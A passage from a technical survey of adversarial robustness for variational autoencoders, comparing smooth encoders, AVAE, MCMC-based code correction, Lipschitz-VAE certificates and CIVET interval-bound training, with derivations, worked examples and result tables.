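| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 87.7% | 1.5× | 15.5 |
| AVAE-SS | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 56.8% | 1.5× | 12.4 |

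These gains are large but depend on the perturbation size. A smooth encoder trained against perturbations of 0.1 is almost useless on digits perturbed by 0.2. AVAE is trained without attacks and declines more gradually as perturbations grow, but its decoder is slightly worse.

The results on CelebA are more mixed. The attack budget was 0.1, and the attack on the smooth encoder used 100 steps from each of 10 starting points. The plain VAE's accuracy under attack was about zero on every task.

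| Attribute | Smooth encoder: no attack | Attacked | AVAE: no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.4% | 86.5% | 97.9% | 85.2% |
| Necklace | 88.0% | 78.9% | 86.1% | 78.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.7% | 33.0% | 95.4% | 68.9% |
| Smiling | 85.7% | 1.1% | 77.7% | 3.6% |
| Lipstick | 80.3% | 0.6% | 81.0% | 7.3% |

The high scores are on rare attributes. Only about 2% of the faces in CelebA are bald and about 12% wear a necklace, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 98% and 88% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. Nearly half of the faces are smiling, so a classifier for that attribute has to rely on the image, and attacks on that attribute almost always succeeded. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, since the plain VAE scored zero even on baldness. But an encoder still isn't robust if attacks on "smiling" succeed 99% of the time, even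 if it is more robust than a plain VAE and preserves the answer "not bald".

Successful attacks looked different on the two models. With the smooth encoder, fooling a moustache classifier required a perturbation that visibly resembled a beard, and the VAE then reconstructed a bearded man. With the plain VAE, the successful perturbation had no visible structure. Reconstructions from attacked smooth encoders were almost always plausible faces. However, these are observations of individual examples. The accuracy figures cover only labels and do not show how far an attacker can move the reconstruction.

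Kuzina and colleagues also suspected a mistake in the reconstruction errors that Cemgil and colleagues reported on ColorMNIST. Those errors were about 1,370, while Kuzina and colleagues' own plain VAE had an error of 261. But Cemgil and colleagues' plain VAE had an error of 1,369, so the defences didn't cause the high errors. They may come from a different network or a different way of computing the error.

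Researchers have since used adversarial training on larger models, and *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies it to the kind of VAE that image generators use to compress images.

### Correcting the code at test time

The defence in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* leaves the trained model unchanged. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution by moving through it in small random steps. The encoder supplies a first code for the received image, attacked or not, and the chain then moves that code towards values that explain the image better. Its target is the true distribution of codes for the received image, which is proportional to

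p(x + d | z) · p(z).

The first factor is high when the decoder's output for z resembles the received image, and the second is high when z is probable under the prior. Kuzina and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the code a random momentum and moves it in several small steps, guided by the gradient of the log of this product. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the samples follow the target distribution.

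The two-pixel model shows that this defence can work when the weakness is in the encoder and the decoder is sound. The clean image (1, 0) has the code 0.5. The attacked image (1, 0.1) has the code 0.9, which decodes to 1.8 in the first pixel. The decoder always outputs 0 in the second pixel, so the attacker's change fits every code equally badly, and the search depends only on the first pixel. With a decoder variance of 0.01, the target distribution has a mean of about 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The chain therefore moves the code from 0.9 back to about 0.5, and the reconstruction is close to (1, 0) again.

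Kuzina and colleagues also prove an inequality. It concerns the total variation distance between two distributions, the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event. The distance between the chain's codes for x + d and the encoder's codes for x is at most A + B + C, where

- A is the distance between the chain's codes and the true distribution for x + d, which shrinks as the chain runs longer
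- B is √( ½ KL( p(z | x) ‖ p(z | x + d) ) ), the effect of the perturbation on the true distribution
- C is √( ½ KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) ) ), the encoder's error on the clean image.

As the perturbation's size approaches zero, B approaches zero faster than the square root of that size. The result explains why the defence might work, but it is not a certificate because it gives no value for A, B or C at any actual perturbation budget.

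The next table compares a plain VAE before and after adding the defence. The attacker had a budget of 0.1 and did not know about the chain.

| Dataset and task | Similarity of reconstructions under attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |
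| ColorMNIST, colour | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% |

The defence protects reconstructions much better than labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier still fails six times out of seven under attack. On clean inputs, reconstruction did not get worse, and the error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478. Classification of clean images did get worse in three of the four table rows, contrary to the abstract's claim that performance on clean inputs does not decrease. This may be because the classifier learned from the encoder's mean codes but then received codes from the chain, which follow a different distribution.

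The defence also adds computing time. With 500 steps of the chain, the time per image rises from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds on MNIST, and from 0.4 to 32 seconds for NVAE on CelebA. The 1,000 steps used in the NVAE experiments take about a minute per image.

Kuzina and colleagues tested whether attacks move codes to improbable places by comparing the probability of codes before and after running the chain, for 500 attacks on MNIST. The chain moved codes to more probable places (p = 0.029). However, they measured probability given the clean image, so a code in the middle of another digit's cluster would also count as improbable. The result therefore doesn't show that attacks exploit gaps between the codes.

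### When the attacker knows about the chain

Kuzina and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence, because the chain needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But an attacker with a copy of the whole VAE does have the decoder, so they also tested an attacker who included the chain in the objective and maximised the squared distance between the corrected codes of x and x + d. The clean and attacked reconstructions were about as similar as the two inputs, so they judged the attack unsuccessful. At large budgets of up to 1, the attacker succeeded only by visibly turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9, and a model that reconstructs the new digit is behaving correctly.

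This is better evidence than the first test, but the attacker's gradient is noisy because every gradient step runs a new random chain. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness may make the defence harder to attack. They used only projected gradient steps and left more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the gradient over many chains.

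Ramanaik and colleagues' attack, GRILL, was generally more effective than older attacks, even when all of them took the defence into account, so tests with the older attacks can make the defence look stronger than it is. But this comparison of attacks doesn't show whether a VAE with the defence is still better than one without it. Ramanaik and colleagues also tested GRILL on a VAE with a total correlation penalty, but not on a plain VAE for comparison.

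Ramanaik and colleagues did not attack the Seatbelt-VAE, smooth encoders or AVAE, so the figures for these three still come from the groups that proposed them. Stronger attacks could lower these figures. When Cemgil and colleagues weakened their own attack on smooth encoders from 100 steps with 10 starting points to 50 steps with one, the measured accuracy was typically much higher.

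## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee?

Barrett and colleagues train a model they call a Lipschitz-VAE, fixing the Lipschitz constants of its encoder and decoder before training. This lets them prove a lower bound on the (r, p)-robustness margin that holds whatever attack is used.

### From reconstructions back to codes

Let z be a code drawn for x, and z′ an independent code drawn for x + d. The decoder has Lipschitz constant a, so

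‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ ≤ a ‖z′ − z‖₂.

If the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, two codes within r/a of each other must produce reconstructions within r of each other. With r = 8 and a = 5, for example, the codes may be up to 1.6 apart. We can therefore bound the distance between the reconstructions by bounding the distance between the two Gaussian codes.

The difference z′ − z is also Gaussian. Its mean is μ(x + d) − μ(x), which has length at most b‖d‖ because the encoder mean has constant b. The variances of independent draws add up, so coordinate j has variance σⱼ(x + d)² + σⱼ(x)². The average squared distance is therefore

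E‖z′ − z‖² = ‖μ(x + d) − μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x + d)‖² + ‖σ(x)‖².

The first term is at most b²‖d‖². For the other two, Barrett and colleagues add a non-negative cross term, which turns the sum into ‖σ(x + d) + σ(x)‖². Since σ(x + d) differs from σ(x) by at most c‖d‖, this is at most (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)², and the result is

E‖z′ − z‖² ≤ b²‖d‖² + (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

### Two bounds on the probability

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. A non-negative quantity with average m exceeds a threshold T with probability at most m/T, so

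P( ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ > r ) ≤ (a²/r²) · [ b²‖d‖² + (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)² ].

Markov's inequality uses only the mean of the distance, so its bound is loose when the distance is usually close to its mean. The second bound uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian. By the triangle inequality, ‖z′ − z‖ is at most b‖d‖ plus the length of the noise, so the reconstructions can be more than r apart only if the noise is longer than r/a − b‖d‖.

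The sum of the squares of k independent standard Gaussian numbers has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, written χ²ₖ. If k is the number of latent coordinates, then

Lipschitz bounds on a VAE's encoder and decoder limit the probability that a perturbation d changes the reconstruction of an input x by more than r. Suppose the encoder is Gaussian with diagonal covariance, its mean is b-Lipschitz, its standard deviation σ is c-Lipschitz, and the decoder mean g is a-Lipschitz. Let z and z′ be independent latent samples from the encodings of x and x + d. If r > ab‖d‖, then P( ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ > r ) ≤ P( χ²ₖ ≥ u ), with u = [ (r/a − b‖d‖) / (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖) ]², where k is the latent dimension and χ²ₖ is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom.

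Barrett and colleagues replace the probability on the right with a known upper bound that has a simple formula:

C · u^(k/2) · e^(−u/2) / (u − k + 2), with C = (1/√π) · exp( ½ (k − (k − 1) log k) ).

It applies when k ≥ 2, u > k − 2, and b‖d‖ ≤ r/a. The theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds.

Suppose that σ is the same for every input, so c = 0, and that r = 8, a = b = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and k = 10. For a perturbation of norm 0.1, Markov's inequality shows that the reconstructions stay within r with probability at least 89%, and the chi-square bound raises this to 99.9%. For a perturbation of norm 0.2, Markov's inequality still guarantees at least 59%, but the chi-square bound gives no guarantee.

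### From a probability to a margin

A margin is the largest perturbation norm t for which one of the bounds still keeps the failure probability at or below 1 − p. For Markov's inequality, that means solving

(b² + c²) t² + 4c‖σ(x)‖ t + 4‖σ(x)‖² − (1 − p)(r/a)² = 0.

The larger root is the certified margin for the input x:

t = [ √( (b² + c²)(1 − p)(r/a)² − 4b²‖σ(x)‖² ) − 2c‖σ(x)‖ ] / (b² + c²).

The published lemma misprints 4‖σ(x)‖² as 4‖σ(x)‖. The quadratic in its proof has the squared term, and the units require it because the formula subtracts (1 − p)(r/a)², a squared length, from it. With c = 5 and the other values as before, the correct margin at p = 0.5 is 0.139, while the misprinted formula gives 0.114. The misprint understates the margin whenever ‖σ(x)‖ is below 1 and can overstate it above 1. With r = 8, a = 5 and p = 0.5, neither version gives a positive margin for ‖σ(x)‖ above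 0.57, so in that setting the misprint can make the margin too small but never produces a false certificate.

The chi-square bound has no closed-form margin, so one finds it numerically. The certificate is the larger of the two margins.

These margins depend on x through σ(x). To get one margin for all inputs, Barrett and colleagues make σ a constant. The term with c then disappears, and the Markov margin becomes

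t = √( (1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b.

Every quantity in this formula is known before training starts. The formula also holds for inputs unlike any in the training data, which an attacker can choose. σ can instead be fixed after training, because the proof uses only its value when the model runs. An upper limit on ‖σ(x)‖ would also suffice.

The table gives the margins for r = 8, a = b = 5, a constant ‖σ‖ of 0.1 and ten latent coordinates.

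| How the margin is computed | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 0.223 | 0.059 |
| Chi-square bound | 0.185 | 0.147 |
| Exact distribution of the code distance | 0.319 | 0.304 |
| Decoding the mean, with no sampling | 0.320 | 0.320 |

The last row involves no probability because the user decodes μ(x) instead of a random code. A perturbation d then moves the output by at most ab‖d‖, which gives a margin of r/(ab) = 8/25.

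The third row is not in the published work. It assumes that all ten coordinates have the same standard deviation, so standard software can compute the distribution of the distance between the codes. The result is almost as good as with no sampling, so most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.32 comes from the two inequalities rather than the noise. The chi-square bound is loose because it uses (2‖σ‖)², a limit on the total variance over all coordinates, as the limit for each one. In this example, each coordinate of z′ − z has a variance of 0.002, but the bound allows 0.04, twenty times as much.

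A σ(x) that varies with the input reduces the certified margin. Raising c from 0 to 5 lowers the best certified margin from 0.223 to 0.139 at p = 0.5, and from 0.147 to 0.028 at p = 0.95.

In these formulas, noise can only weaken the guarantee. If noise makes the decoder flatter during training, a certificate that already assumes a value for *a* can't reflect that benefit.

### Building a network with a chosen constant

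The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but for an unconstrained network this product can be far too large. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a two-layer example in which the first layer computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes ReLU(−1000y). The product of the constants is a million, but the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0. They cite earlier measurements in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. A certificate computed from such a product would be useless, so Barrett and colleagues constrain every layer during training.

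Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function. The Lipschitz constant of the multiplication is the largest singular value of W. Barrett and colleagues set all the singular values to 1, which makes W orthonormal, following *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018). Dividing W by its largest singular value would also make the constant 1, but it would shrink the smaller singular values too, and after several layers the network might stretch distances much less than its constant allows.

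Their tool is Björck orthonormalization, an iteration that moves a matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one. In its simplest form, each step replaces W with

W ( I + ½ (I − WᵀW) ).

This changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the singular directions alone. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. A very small value takes longer because each step multiplies it by only about 1.5, so 0.001 needs around 17 steps to get close to 1. A large value can make the iteration diverge. For example, 3 becomes −9 after one step. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend rescaling W first so that no singular value exceeds 1. The values then approach 1 from below.

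The iteration is differentiable, so training can pass gradients through it. Barrett and colleagues ran 3 steps in every forward pass for most of training and raised this to 50 at the end. After training, one can store the final matrices, and the model then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network.

The activation function also affects what a network with a Lipschitz bound can represent. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it discards part of the signal by replacing negative numbers with 0. Anil and colleagues studied networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and monotonic activations that act on each number separately and have Lipschitz constant 1. They proved that if the slope of such a network is 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so it cannot represent even the absolute value function.

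GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (3, −1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, 2, 5). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and of any gradient passing back through it. It is still non-linear because the order depends on the input. It can also reproduce ReLU, because the larger number in the pair (y, 0) is ReLU(y).

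A network built from these parts has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. To raise this bound to M, Barrett and colleagues multiply the output of each of the L weight matrices by M^(1/L). With M = 5 and three layers, each factor is about 1.71, and the three factors multiply to 5.

### A factor of four left unused

The decoder's last activation is a sigmoid rather than GroupSort, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Barrett and colleagues take the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant to be 1, but its slope never exceeds ¼, so a decoder trained with M = 5 has a constant of at most 1.25. Using this smaller value of a in their theorem gives a much larger margin for the same network.

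The next table compares the two ways of counting for M = 5, 7, 10 and 12, the values that Barrett and colleagues used to test the global margin. It uses r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1, ten latent coordinates and b = M, and takes the larger of the Markov and chi-square margins.

| M | a = M: p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | a = M/4: p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
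| 10 | 0.05 | none | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.04 | none | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If 95% of reconstructions must stay within the tolerance, the published way of counting gives no certificate at M = 10, but counting the sigmoid correctly does give one. A smaller a also reduces the effect of the noise, so the columns for 0.5 and 0.95 are nearly equal on the right of the table.

The product ab can also be a loose bound, because the encoder and decoder may stretch most in different directions or at different images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the same problem in networks that label every pixel of an image. A Lipschitz certificate allows for every output within a certain distance, including many that no permitted input produces.

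### The tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Barrett and colleagues used small networks and trained all the models on a 2017 laptop. The networks for the encoder mean, the encoder standard deviation and the decoder each had three fully connected layers with 512 hidden units, and most of the latent codes had ten dimensions.

The margins they proved for r = 8 and p = 0.5 were often much smaller than the margins estimated by attack. They accept that the bounds are loose and argue that this may be unavoidable for a guarantee made before training. They think the method suits cases where robustness must be certain, even if the certified level is lower than what the model achieves in practice.

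On the same MNIST images, Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every Lipschitz constant tested, and the margins grew as the constant shrank. Changing the fixed noise made little difference by comparison. In one example, a maximum damage attack with a budget of 3 ruined the standard VAE's reconstructions but not the Lipschitz-VAE's. A latent-space attack that tried to turn a 7 into a 2 worked better on both models as the budget grew, but at any given budget it was less successful on a Lipschitz-VAE with M = 5.

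An attack may fail only because its search was poor. A Lipschitz-VAE avoids one cause of poor searches, the near-zero singular values that GRILL works around, because all of its singular values are 1. But the final sigmoid can still shrink the gradient when pixels are close to black or white.

The useful range for the Lipschitz constant M was about 5 to 10. Below 5, reconstructions became too poor, and above 10 the models were about as easy to attack as a standard VAE. Within the range, a smaller M made the model more robust but worsened its reconstructions, as measured by the average log-likelihood on the test set. Choosing M from the table of margins alone would therefore favor M = 5, which has the best certificate but the worst reconstructions in the range.

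### Codes that spread out

Limiting the constants also made the Lipschitz-VAEs' encoders spread their codes far beyond the prior, N(0, I), whereas the codes in a standard VAE cluster around it.

A decoder with a small Lipschitz constant needs codes that are far apart. If its constant is 1.25, two codes must be at least 8 apart to produce images that are 10 apart, but two codes drawn from a ten-dimensional prior are typically only about 4.5 apart. The encoder can separate the codes enough, because its own constant of 5 allows it to map images that are 10 apart to codes up to 50 apart. The KL term penalises codes far from the prior, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that the gain in reconstruction usually outweighs the penalty.

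Spreading the codes out has two drawbacks. People often generate new images by decoding codes drawn from the prior, and if the training codes lie elsewhere, the decoder has not been trained on such draws. The encoder's Gaussians also overlap less, which makes the model more like the lookup table that Willetts and colleagues warned about.

The remedy is to give the KL term a weight β above 1. In models with two-dimensional codes, this pulled the codes back towards the prior, as the explanation predicts. Barrett and colleagues show the effect in plots of the latent space but do not measure how the extra weight affects the reconstructions or the estimated margins. The certificate doesn't change, because it depends only on the Lipschitz constants and σ, not on where the codes lie, so it holds even if the model has become a lookup table.

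### How much protection a margin of 0.22 gives

A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.22 could change every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.008, about two of 256 grey levels, or a single pixel by 0.22. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues used perturbations with an average norm of 2.96 on MNIST, about thirteen times as large. Even the corrected margin of 1.14 would not cover perturbations of that size.

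The output tolerance of r = 8 is generous for MNIST, where the largest possible distance between two images is 28. A typical digit has a norm of about 9, so erasing it would change the image by only slightly more than r. A reconstruction could turn into a different digit and still satisfy the guarantee. Without sampling, the certified margin is proportional to r. With M = 5, lowering r to 2 would reduce the margin from 0.32 to 0.08, or from 1.28 to 0.32 with the sigmoid counted correctly.

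No single value of r would solve this, because ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same digit. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 changes an image by 5.6 and leaves the digit legible. Changing 20 pixels from black to white changes the image by only 4.5, but can make a 3 into an 8 by closing its open side. The proof could use a different distance on the output, but only if someone could bound the decoder's Lipschitz constant in that distance.

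### Later Lipschitz architectures

The theorem needs only valid values of a, b and c. The networks don't have to be small or fully connected, so any better way of building networks with known constants would carry over to VAEs. Most of the progress since 2022 has been on classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to 1–2 billion parameters and certified them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A classifier's certificate takes a single forward pass, because the winning class's lead over the runner-up shows how far the input can move without changing the label.

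Some of the components needed to build an image autoencoder with a controlled Lipschitz constant now exist. A convolutional decoder enlarges its input step by step with transposed convolutions, and *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) includes an orthogonal version of these. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) provides replacements for batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values and destroys control over the constant, and for residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and ten such blocks in a row can reach 1,024.

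Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the mechanism that lets a network weigh each part of an image against the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network built around attention, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A Lipschitz bound for an encoder or decoder with standard attention would therefore require replacing the attention layer or restricting the proof to a limited range of inputs.

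Kuang and colleagues tested several of the newer layers on autoencoders. They trained deterministic autoencoders on MNIST and required the whole map from input to reconstruction to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, a much stricter limit than that of Barrett and colleagues. A model that reconstructs its data perfectly cannot have a lower constant, because it must preserve the distances between nearby images. Principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method of compression, also has a constant of 1, which made it a natural baseline. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training set, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the methods.

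| Method | 8 latent numbers | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| AOL | 38.85 | 20.18 | 5.11 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| GroupSort, pairs | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| GroupSort, whole layer | 37.87 | 17.26 | 6.59 |
| Quadrature network | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

Sandwich, AOL and SLL are layers designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Under this limit, the established methods beat PCA by less than 1%, if at all. Kuang and colleagues' quadrature network had an error 12 to 24% below PCA's at every code size they tested. It replaces each number x in a layer with the pair (cos x, sin x), which preserves small distances exactly, and its training penalises the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

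The result shows that a tight constraint can limit a neural network so much that it only matches PCA and gains nothing from its non-linear layers. It also helps explain the higher constants of Barrett and colleagues, since an encoder with constant 5 and a decoder with constant 1.25 allow the whole map to stretch distances by a factor of up to 6.25.

The quadrature network does not yet provide a better certificate for a VAE. Kuang and colleagues used autoencoders without random codes, did not attack them, and ran the experiment with one random seed. The Lipschitz bound of 1 holds in a norm that the model learns during training. If that norm gives one direction ten times the weight of another, the map could stretch ordinary ℓ2 distances by a factor of up to ten.

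Other recent autoencoders control stretching for different reasons:

- *Deep Symmetric Autoencoders from the Eckart-Young-Schmidt Perspective* (2025) ties the decoder's weights to the encoder's. In the orthogonal version, this gives direct control over both Lipschitz constants.
- Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, penalise an encoder that stretches or shrinks the distances between training samples too much. The aim is a latent space that preserves the shape of the data.
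- Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, require a VAE's decoder to stretch distances by at least a set amount. This prevents posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same Gaussian and the code carries no information.
- *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) bounds the decoder's stretching from both sides, with limits that vary across the latent space.

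A penalty like that of Zhan and colleagues cannot replace a constraint in the theorem. The penalty acts on distances between samples, so, like the ELBO, it has no effect in directions where the data never vary, such as x₂ in the two-pixel model.

Barrett and colleagues set an upper limit on how much the decoder can stretch distances between codes. A decoder whose output doesn't depend on the code meets this limit and has an infinite margin. Adding a lower limit would rule out such a decoder.

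## What do interval bounds guarantee?

Interval bounds apply to one image at a time, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes a network's steepest behaviour over all inputs, including ones it will never receive. A verifier starts from the range that each pixel can take within the budget and works out a range for every value the network computes, layer by layer. Xu and colleagues based CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training), a training method for VAEs, on this idea. It bounds the reconstruction error quantile, the threshold that the error stays below with probability at least 1 − δ.

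### Intervals through one layer

An ℓ∞ budget gives every pixel its own range, so the allowed inputs form a box. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + v, and the input box has centre c and half-widths h. The outputs then lie in a box with

centre Wc + v and half-widths |W|h,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This procedure is called interval bound propagation, or IBP.

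Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. The first layer has three outputs.

| Output | Centre | Half-width | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 0.2 | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.5, 0.9] |
| y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| y₃ = x₂ − x₁ + 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | [−0.3, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range.

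These ranges are exact, but the bounds become loose at the next layer. If that layer computes y₁ − y₂, the true result is 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.8], twice as wide, because it combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂ even though no single input produces both. The excess can build up over many layers. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size.

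Interval bounds are very loose on a decoder with ordinary training. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tested the decoder of an MNIST VAE. They put a box around the encoder's mean code and tried to prove that every code in the box decodes to within a squared distance of 40.97 of the image, which is the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label. Interval bounds proved this for half the images only when the box extended no more than about 0.01 standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate. Semidefinite programming, which is slower but tracks some relations between the activations, proved it for half the images with a box extending about 0.5 standard deviations.

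Neither box is big enough to contain the codes that the VAE samples. With ten latent coordinates, fewer than one in ten thousand codes has every coordinate within half a standard deviation of the mean. But the ends of the intervals are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can minimise the bound directly and find a network for which interval arithmetic gives tight bounds.

### A box that holds the code

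CIVET has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty at once, the attacker's choice of d and the encoder's noise. It does so in three steps:

1. Propagate the input box through the encoder. This gives a range for each coordinate of μ(x + d) and an upper limit on each coordinate of σ(x + d).
2. Choose a box S in latent space such that, for every allowed d, the code lies in S with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the support set.
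3. Propagate S through the decoder and compute an upper bound t on the reconstruction error over S.

To prove that t bounds the error quantile, let d be any allowed perturbation. The code for x + d lies in S with probability at least 1 − δ. The decoder is deterministic and t bounds the error for every code in S, so the error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ. The quantile for this d therefore cannot exceed t. Since d was arbitrary, the largest quantile over all allowed perturbations cannot exceed t either.

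The argument uses S only to discard unlikely codes. A code outside S may still decode well, but the proof does not count it toward the guarantee. The argument also works for a set of activations at any hidden layer of the decoder, but Xu and colleagues choose the latent layer because the distribution there is a known Gaussian.

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar argument. In it, the probability of a bad output is at most the probability that the code leaves a box plus the probability that a linear bound, valid inside the box, crosses a limit. The second term accounts for where in the box the codes are likely to fall, whereas CIVET treats every code in S as equally dangerous. But the paper only verifies a trained model, and its experiment uses a neural process, a related model that predicts functions.

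### How wide the box has to be

Suppose the code has one coordinate, the encoder's mean can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], its standard deviation is at most 0.2, and δ is 0.05. Xu and colleagues extend the range of means by ζ on each side, so S = [0.4 − ζ, 0.6 + ζ].

The smallest ζ depends on which Gaussian puts the least probability inside S. Widening a Gaussian always lowers its probability inside an interval that contains its mean, so the worst standard deviation is 0.2. Moving the mean away from the middle of S also lowers the probability, so the worst mean is 0.4 or 0.6, and by symmetry the two are equally bad. For a mean of 0.6, the requirement is

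Φ(ζ/0.2) + Φ(ζ/0.2 + 1) − 1 = 0.95.

A binary search gives ζ ≈ 0.336, so S is roughly [0.06, 0.94].

With several coordinates, the code is inside the box only if every coordinate is within its interval. The noise in each coordinate is independent once the input is fixed, so the probabilities multiply. If 32 coordinates each had 95% coverage, the whole code might be inside the box only 19% of the time. To get 95% coverage for the whole code, each coordinate needs coverage of 0.95^(1/32), about 99.84%. The table applies the same ranges of mean and standard deviation to every coordinate.

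| Latent coordinates | Coverage needed in each | Box in each coordinate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | [0.06, 0.94] | 0.87 |
| 32 | 99.84% | [−0.19, 1.19] | 1.38 |
| 64 | 99.92% | [−0.23, 1.23] | 1.46 |

As the number of coordinates increases, each side of the box grows slowly, but the corners, which the decoder's bound must also cover, move far from the codes. With 32 coordinates, 95% of codes lie within 7 standard deviations of the worst-case mean, while the nearest corner is about 17 standard deviations away.

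Interval bounds can be loose even for a simple decoder. Suppose an image has one pixel with value 0.5 and the decoder outputs the code unchanged. The largest squared error over [0.06, 0.94] is 0.19, and if the encoder can reach a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, this is also the 95th percentile of the error. If the image instead has 32 such pixels, each copied from its own coordinate, the bound rises to about 0.48 per pixel. The true 95th percentile of the mean squared error is only about 0.07, because the noise almost never pushes all 32 pixels to their extremes at once. The bound is nearly seven times too large, even though the decoder is linear and interval arithmetic makes no error on it.

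Xu and colleagues suggest that other shapes, such as zonotopes or octagons, could fit the codes more closely. Unlike boxes, zonotopes can represent dependence between coordinates.

### Training on several boxes

Training only on the 95% box would put all the weight on the largest and loosest set. Widening an interval from three standard deviations to four makes it a third longer but captures only about 0.26% more of a Gaussian's probability. CIVET therefore uses several support sets, with δ₁ > δ₂ > … > δₙ, and weights each by the probability it adds:

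loss = (1 − δ₁) t₁ + (δ₁ − δ₂) t₂ + … + (δₙ₋₁ − δₙ) tₙ,

where tᵢ is the decoder's error bound over the box for δᵢ. The main experiments use δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05. For the one-pixel example, this gives the following.

| δ | Box | Error bound t | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | [0.29, 0.71] | 0.044 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | [0.21, 0.79] | 0.083 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | [0.06, 0.94] | 0.190 | 0.15 |

The weighted loss is about 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the largest box alone. It works like a rough numerical integral of the error over the code's distribution. The weighted loss is only a training objective, and the certificate for δ = 0.05 must still cover the whole 95% box.

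CIVET adds this loss to the ordinary VAE loss. Training starts with 250 batches of the ordinary loss, then raises the perturbation budget from zero to its full value over the next 250.

In tests on the wireless model FIRE, using more boxes or spacing them further apart improved performance when there was no attack, but past a certain point it weakened the certificate. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very small box regularises the network less and leaves out too much of the code's distribution.

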